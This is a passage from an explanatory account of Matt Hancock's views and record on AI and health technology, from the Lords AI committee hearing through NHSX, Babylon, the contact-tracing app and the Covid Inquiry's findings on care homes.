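Hancock answered that "one person's sale is another person's investment". He said the important thing was that people in Britain developed and used AI, whoever owned the shares, and that ARM was still expanding in the UK. He thought Silicon Valley had become strong because founders sold their companies, invested the money in new ones and passed on their experience, so that each generation of start-ups found more capital than the last. America had begun a generation earlier, he said, and Britain would need about that long to catch up.

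Puttnam then asked about golden shares, which give a government a veto over the sale of a company. Hancock opposed them. He said Britain had done well out of welcoming foreign money, and that "sometimes welcoming investment means allowing people to buy the equity".

The cycle he described is real, but ARM is not a very good example of it. It had been listed for 18 years when SoftBank bought it, and institutional investors held most of its shares, so the founders probably received only a small part of the price. Hancock said the sale had brought "many billions" into British investment but did not say how he knew. He was also less of a free-marketeer than he sounded. He told Puttnam that at some stages of growth, the state-owned British Business Bank was backing about 40% of the capital in the market.

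Later events support both men a little. ARM kept its headquarters in Cambridge, as Hancock expected. But when SoftBank relisted the company in 2023, it chose New York, despite lobbying from British ministers. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, is a better test for AI. It is still largely based in Britain and employs many researchers there, as Hancock wanted. Yet before his November statement, Burnham had to phone its chair, Demis Hassabis, to ask what the company was seeing in its own research.

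Policy has moved towards Puttnam's position. A 2021 law lets ministers block takeovers on national security grounds, and AI is one of the fields in which buyers must notify the government. Ingham (2026), in *State to take ‘aggressive’ stakes in Britain’s fastest-growing firms, says Kyle*, reported that the then business secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted the state to spend billions of pounds on larger stakes in growing British companies. In October, HM Treasury announced a package that included help for home-grown AI firms to expand, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A stake gives the state less control than a golden share, since a minority owner can usually be outvoted, but it goes well beyond Hancock's view that what mattered was where the work was done.

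### Large technology companies

Hollick asked what the government would do about the dominance of companies such as Google, which he said had more than 70% of the search market. He was worried about established rivals as well as the start-ups that these companies bought.

Hancock said the test of competition was whether a new company could enter the market. He thought many of these markets passed it, and that a company could be very large and still face strong competition. This was the weaker half of his answer, because he said later in the session that a bigger dataset makes an AI more powerful, which gives a company that already has the data an advantage that a newcomer cannot easily match.

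He was more interested in how the companies behaved. He said their founders had been essentially libertarian and had assumed that connecting more people was always good. He wanted to temper this with the principle of not harming others. Government, he argued, should promote the companies' freedom, but "not the freedom to trample on the freedom of others". He applied this to copyright, harm to children and terrorist material online, and said ministers did not have to start from scratch, because political philosophers had worked on the problem for a couple of hundred years. He named none of them, but his principle is close to John Stuart Mill's in *On Liberty* (1859), that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others.

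Mill's principle works well for material that harms someone, but it is much less useful for Hollick's question, because a company can take customers from its rivals without restricting anyone's freedom, and in a competitive market it is supposed to. Parliament eventually dealt with the two problems separately. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers harmful material, and a 2024 Act gave the competition regulator special powers over the largest digital companies. The regulator used these powers in 2025 to designate Google's search business for closer regulation.

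### Autonomous weapons

Ridley told Hancock that the committee had held a "spooky" session on autonomous weapons the week before. Since 2011 the Ministry of Defence had counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Witnesses had said that this definition was far stricter than other countries' and would exclude almost every weapon for the foreseeable future. Ridley asked whether the definition still stood and whether Britain should change it.

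Hancock noted that this was another department's business and answered a slightly different question. He said that there was no internationally agreed definition, and that the government thought existing humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, was enough to regulate any weapons that might be developed. He said the right place to discuss the matter was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where government experts had met in Geneva the previous month.

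This argument has some merit, because humanitarian law already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian deaths, whatever the weapon. Critics reply that the rules assume a person is making the judgement. If a machine selects the target, it may be hard to say who decided that the attack was proportionate, or whom to prosecute if it was not.

He did not answer Ridley's actual question. The committee returned to it and recommended in its report that Britain bring its definition into line with other countries'. The government declined to do so in its formal response that June, *AI in the UK*. By then Hancock was Secretary of State at one of the departments responsible for the response, though the decision belonged to the Ministry of Defence. In its 2022 AI policy, the ministry still held that existing law was enough.

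### Health data and trust since 2025

Since leaving Parliament, Hancock has spoken about AI mainly in connection with health. In January 2025 he joined a panel at Google Cloud's London office with people from the drug company Bayer and several health technology firms. According to Health Tech World's *Hancock joins Future Health event to set out health tech agenda* (2025), the panel thought that AI products did best in healthcare when they solved one specific problem, such as moving patients around in real time to relieve emergency departments. It also complained about scattered NHS data and slow purchasing. The article attributes none of these points to Hancock by name, so they are weak evidence of his own views.

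The New World quoted the organisers' advance description of his September 2026 Nudgestock talk, which gave its title as "The nation's trust in your hands" and its theme as the public's need to trust data. No account of the talk seems to have been published, so whether he gave it is unconfirmed.

If the 2026 description is accurate, Hancock's emphasis has shifted from what institutions must do to what the public must learn. In 2017, when a bishop on the Lords committee asked him how the public could come to trust AI, he replied that this was the reason for setting up the ethics centre. Institutions first had to work out what the technology should be allowed to do. By 2021, as Health Secretary, he was saying that "the citizen owns their data", in a speech covered by Computer Weekly's *Matt Hancock at CogX* (2021). His optimism about data has hardly changed in ten years, but he is no longer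 a minister defending a policy. He has reportedly founded a healthcare company and may have a commercial interest in people using data to look after themselves.

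## Health Secretary: NHS technology and the pandemic

Seven months before he became Health Secretary, Hancock, who had never been a health minister, spoke to the Lords committee on AI about the spread of new technology through the NHS. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he said that if ministers try to drive a particular technology from the top down, "that will be a struggle". He said that if a hospital shows that using data in a certain way reduces deaths, other hospitals soon copy it. He thought the centre should provide "the structure and the permission" and leave clinicians to adopt the technology. When Viscount Ridley said the NHS was often very slow to adopt it, Hancock agreed that nobody had solved this problem.

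The best-known failed top-down project was the National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and tried to give hospitals centrally chosen record systems. Ministers dismantled it in 2011, and it cost nearly £10 billion.

### The technology plan and NHSX

Hancock's October 2018 technology plan let hospitals choose their own systems, provided that these met national security standards and could exchange data with each other. A month earlier he had published a code of conduct for data-driven health technology. Its ten principles for companies included being open about the limits of their data and algorithms, and producing evidence that a product worked and was worth the money. The code was voluntary, so hospitals could still buy products that did not meet it.

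In December 2018 Hancock banned the NHS from buying fax machines. Hospitals still had about 9,000, and he gave them until the end of March 2020 to stop using them. Some missed the deadline. The ban was a central order, but a fairly harmless one, because hospitals could choose their own replacement.

NHSX was a bigger step towards central control. Several national bodies had shared responsibility for NHS technology, and Hancock wanted one unit to direct policy and oversee about £1 billion of spending a year. NHSX began work in July 2019 under Matthew Gould, an official who had worked with Hancock at DCMS. But NHS Digital, which built and ran the national systems, remained separate.

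NHSX lasted less than three years. In November 2021 a government-commissioned review by Laura Wade-Gery, a former retail executive, recommended that NHS England absorb both NHSX and NHS Digital, which it had done by February 2023. That month the Commons health committee's expert panel rated the government's progress on digitising the NHS "inadequate". The panel was judging promises made under several Health Secretaries, so Hancock deserves only some of the blame.

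### The NHS AI Lab

In August 2019 Hancock announced £250 million for an NHS AI Lab, which NHSX would run with another NHS body. The lab's main scheme, the AI in Health and Care Award, paid companies and hospitals to develop products and test them on patients. By June 2023 the government had put £123 million into 86 technologies. The lab also helped build a national database of chest scans from Covid patients, which researchers could use to train and test software.

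This was the policy closest to what he had told the Lords, because the award paid for the clinical evidence that was meant to persuade other hospitals. Some of the best results came from stroke care, where the award supported software from the Oxford company Brainomix that reads brain scans and helps doctors decide who needs a thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the share of stroke patients having the operation rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at hospitals in the evaluation. It also rose elsewhere, from 1.6% to 2.6%, so the software probably explains only part of the increase.

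### Babylon

Hancock was much less careful about evidence with Babylon, a London company that offered video appointments and an AI symptom checker. Its NHS service, GP at Hand, let patients register with a practice in Fulham and consult most of its doctors by phone. Hancock, who was a patient, spoke at the company's headquarters in September 2018 and said he wanted services like GP at Hand to be available across the country.

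That November he praised Babylon in a supplement that the company had sponsored in the *Evening Standard*, then edited by his former boss, George Osborne. Labour complained that he had broken the ministerial code by endorsing a commercial product. Hancock responded that he supported health technology in general and wanted other companies to compete with Babylon. The complaint led to no published finding against him.

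The defence is reasonable as far as his motives go, but a Health Secretary's praise is valuable to a company that wants NHS patients, whatever he thinks of its rivals. The evidence for Babylon's software was also thin. In June 2018 the company had claimed that it did better than the average trainee on questions like those in the GPs' exam. In a letter to *The Lancet* that November, Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong argued that Babylon's study did not show convincingly that the software could outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and that it might do much worse.

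GP at Hand grew to more than 100,000 patients, most of them young adults. Other practices complained that it took the healthy patients whose funding helped pay for everyone else's care. Babylon listed in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion, lost almost all of that value, and collapsed in August 2023. An American company, eMed, bought the British business and kept the service running.

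### The contact-tracing app

Hancock announced an NHS contact-tracing app in April 2020, and NHSX began a trial on the Isle of Wight in early May. Phones with the app used Bluetooth to exchange anonymous codes when they were close together, and each phone kept a list of the codes it received. There was a dispute over what should happen when a user fell ill.

In NHSX's design, the ill person's phone uploaded its list of contacts to a central database. A central computer worked out who was at risk and sent the warnings. Apple and Google offered a system in which the phone uploaded only the codes it had sent out. Every other phone downloaded these codes and checked them against its own list, so no central body learned who had met whom.

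NHSX had good reasons for storing contacts centrally. Epidemiologists could have seen how the virus was spreading and adjusted the definition of a risky contact, and the system could have detected people making false reports. Privacy campaigners feared that the government would have a map of people's social contacts and find other uses for it.

The central design failed because Apple restricts how apps use Bluetooth when they are not open on the screen, and it lifted the restriction only for apps that used its own system. In tests, NHSX's app detected about 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. The Apple and Google version detected 99% of phones, although it was poor at judging distance. Hancock dropped the central design on 18 June, after spending nearly £12 million, and blamed Apple for refusing to change its software. But Apple's restriction was public knowledge when the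 work began, and outside experts had warned about it before the trial.

The replacement app used the Apple and Google system and launched across England and Wales on 24 September 2020. Chris Wymant, Luca Ferretti and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2021) that about 16.5 million people regularly used it and that it sent 1.7 million warnings by the end of the year. They estimated that it prevented 284,000 infections based on a model, or 594,000 based on a comparison of areas with higher and lower uptake. Both estimates have wide margins, but even the lowest figure in their range, about 108,000, would be a worthwhile result for a phone app. Some of the researchers had advised on the app.

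The app was a small part of NHS Test and Trace, the national service for testing people and phoning their contacts. The service had a budget of £37 billion over two years, and the Public Accounts Committee said in March 2021 that there was no clear evidence of its overall effect on infections. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported in October 2026 that the Inquiry's findings on the service were due in November.

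### GP records and who owns them

In May 2021 NHS Digital announced that it would start collecting the records of about 55 million patients from GP practices in England on 1 July, for planning and research. It would replace names and NHS numbers with codes. Patients had until 23 June to opt out, but NHS Digital did not write to them individually.

Doctors' organisations objected that most patients had not heard of the plan. Campaigners worried about which companies would get access, and pointed out that removing names does not make a detailed medical history anonymous. Someone who knows when a person had a child and broke a leg may be able to find the rest of that person's record. On 8 June the government delayed the start until September.

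Hancock told the CogX technology festival that month that citizens own their data. In law, patients have rights over their records, such as seeing them and correcting errors, but nobody owns the information. The principle was awkward for his own plan, since people usually expect an owner to give permission first.

There is a decent argument for an opt-out scheme, because research that uses only volunteers' records can miss the groups most likely to be ill. But that argument depends on people knowing that they can refuse. More than a million people opted out in one month that summer. In July, after Hancock had resigned, ministers dropped the September date and said collection would wait until patients could have their data deleted and researchers could work on it in a secure system without taking copies away. Oxford's OpenSAFELY project had already analysed millions of GP records in roughly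 this way during the pandemic.

### Tests and contracts

On 2 April 2020, when Britain was doing about 10,000 Covid tests a day, Hancock promised 100,000 a day by the end of the month. On 1 May he announced a total of 122,347. This included 27,497 kits that the government had posted to people's homes and 12,872 that it had sent to other sites, whether or not anyone had used them. Without them, the total was about 82,000.

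Hancock missed the target by any ordinary definition of a test, but capacity still rose about eightfold in a month. He argued that the target had made the system move faster. Sir David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to him in June that the published figures seemed to be aimed at showing the largest possible number of tests, even at the expense of understanding.

The department also bought protective equipment very quickly, often without competition. The Good Law Project, a campaign group, took Hancock to court, and in February 2021 the High Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully by failing to publish details of many contracts within the legal limit of 30 days. The court did not find that any contract was corrupt. Hancock said the notices were on average just over a fortnight late because his staff had been busy getting equipment to hospitals. This explains the delay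 fairly well, but the rule mattered more than usual when ministers were awarding contracts worth billions without tenders.

### Vaccines

The vaccine programme is the best part of Hancock's pandemic record. On 8 December 2020 the NHS gave the world's first dose of a fully tested Covid vaccine outside a trial. By the time he resigned the following June, about 44 million people in the UK had received a first dose and 32 million had received a second.

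Many people share the credit for the vaccine programme. Kate Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce, in the business department, chose and bought the vaccines, and the NHS gave most of the injections. Hancock says he insisted on ordering 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine when officials had proposed 30 million, a claim that rests largely on his word. The Covid Inquiry has praised the programme in two reports. Hallett called its start "a remarkable achievement" in *Module 2 Report*. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* covered the later report on vaccines.

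His most disputed vaccine policy was making vaccination compulsory for care home staff, which he announced in June 2021 and took effect after he had left office. In evidence published in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Day 37* (2024), he called the matter "cut and dried", arguing that an unvaccinated carer was more likely to accidentally give a resident a fatal disease. The Inquiry's lawyer suggested to him that there was also a moral case against sacking people who had worked through the worst of the pandemic. The economists Sourafel Girma and David Paton estimated that the rule cut staffing in care homes for older people by 3% to 4%, in a sector already short of workers. The government repealed the rule in March 2022.

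### What colleagues could believe

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, can compel evidence and criticise individuals but cannot rule on legal liability. It had published six reports by the end of October 2026. The second, from November 2025, covers decisions at the centre of government and is the most critical of Hancock personally.

Hallett found that Hancock had assured Downing Street and the Cabinet Office that his department was coping when it was under severe pressure. According to *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025), the report says these assurances "obscured the reality and the need for more action". Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that Hancock said things too early and without evidence, and had to backtrack days later. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, described his "nuclear levels of confidence". Dominic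 Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, and Sir Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary, suggested replacing him. Johnson thought Hancock was doing a good job in difficult circumstances and that moving him would be too disruptive.

Hancock denied lying to or misleading colleagues, and said "nobody raised any of these issues with me at the time", but his most senior official, Sir Chris Wormald, recalled discussing them with him once. Wormald had believed the complaints came from a few people who disliked Hancock. Cummings certainly disliked him, but Vallance and Sedwill are harder to dismiss, and the Inquiry concluded that the concerns were widespread and justified. Still, it mainly criticised him for being overconfident and not candid about problems, which is a lesser charge than deliberate lying.

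Hancock said he had been the one raising the alarm in early 2020. ITV News' *Covid Inquiry* (2023) reported his evidence that his department had been trying to "wake up Whitehall" from mid-January, and that others did not take its concerns seriously enough until the end of February. Hallett's findings partly support this. She called February 2020 "a lost month" and blamed all four UK governments. But if Hancock's department was also telling Downing Street it was coping, that would have made its warnings easier to ignore.

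Hancock and Hallett also agree that lockdown came too late. Hancock said that locking down three weeks earlier would have cut deaths in the first wave by 90%, according to BBC News (2023). Hallett estimated that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000, by July 2020. Both estimates depend heavily on the modelling. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page, the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented the modelling.

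In November 2024, Hancock said of hospitals that "the system as a whole withstood the pressure", BBC News reported. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that he and his team "did everything we possibly could", though not every decision was perfect. The Inquiry's healthcare report of March 2026 was slightly less positive. Homecare Association (2026) quotes Hallett's summary, "we coped, but only just", and says the report found that the NHS was already overstretched when the pandemic began.

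### Care homes and the "protective ring"

On 15 May 2020 Hancock told a press conference that the government had tried "right from the start" to put a protective ring around care homes. Three days later he told the Commons that it had absolutely done so, according to the blog post *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026). He had pointed to official advice that began in February, but that advice told care homes it was very unlikely that anyone in them would catch the virus, and the government did not withdraw it until mid-March.

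The Inquiry's report on the care sector, published on 20 October 2026, found Hancock's claim of a protective ring around care homes "unfounded" (Fox and Pickover, 2026, *Matt Hancock’s care home protective ring claim ‘unfounded’, Covid report finds*). No such protection existed until mid-April. More than 43,000 people died with Covid in UK care homes between March 2020 and July 2022. Hallett said in a statement that care homes had "insufficient protection at the time they most needed it", and that "protecting the NHS" sometimes came at the expense of people who used and provided care (Dementia Community, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)*).

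The main argument is over the discharge of hospital patients into care homes. English hospitals sent about 25,000 people to care homes between 17 March and 15 April 2020, according to the mathematician Yates's (2026) summary of the report. Hallett accepted that hospitals needed the beds and did not criticise the decision to speed up discharges. There were too few tests to check everyone. She criticised England, Wales and Northern Ireland for not at first advising care homes to isolate every new arrival, although by mid-March there was enough evidence that people without symptoms might spread the virus. Scotland gave this advice earlier.

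The High Court had found much the same fault in April 2022, in a case brought by two women whose fathers had died in care homes. It ruled that the discharge policy in England was unlawful because ministers and officials had not considered the risk from people without symptoms, or whether to advise isolating new arrivals for up to 14 days. The judges rejected the women's human rights claims. Hancock's spokesman said Public Health England, a government agency, had failed to tell ministers what it knew about the risk.

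Hancock defended the discharge policy again at the Inquiry in July 2025. He called it the least bad choice and said nobody had shown him an alternative that would have saved more lives. He also said he had few means of controlling the care sector. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 6 Day 3 Transcript* (2025) records him agreeing that his department set policy while councils commissioned care, an arrangement he said dated back to the founding of the NHS.

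Hallett largely accepted the point about control, and found that ministers could not easily see what was happening in such a fragmented system. That is a good explanation for the shortages of protective equipment and the missing data, but not for the lack of isolation advice, because the department wrote the guidance itself and could change it without permission. Nobody had finished the planning for social care that a 2016 pandemic exercise had called for, and Hancock had been in charge for more than 18 months when the virus arrived.

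It is unclear how many deaths the discharges caused. Public Health England estimated in 2021 that infected patients from hospital had started only 1.6% of care home outbreaks, and Hancock used this figure in his defence. The estimate relied on positive tests, which few patients had in March and early April 2020, so the true share was probably higher. But staff and visitors also brought in the virus, and isolating new arrivals would not have prevented that. Low sick pay made this worse because some carers could not afford to stay at home. The Inquiry now wants financial support for them to be ready before the next pandemic.
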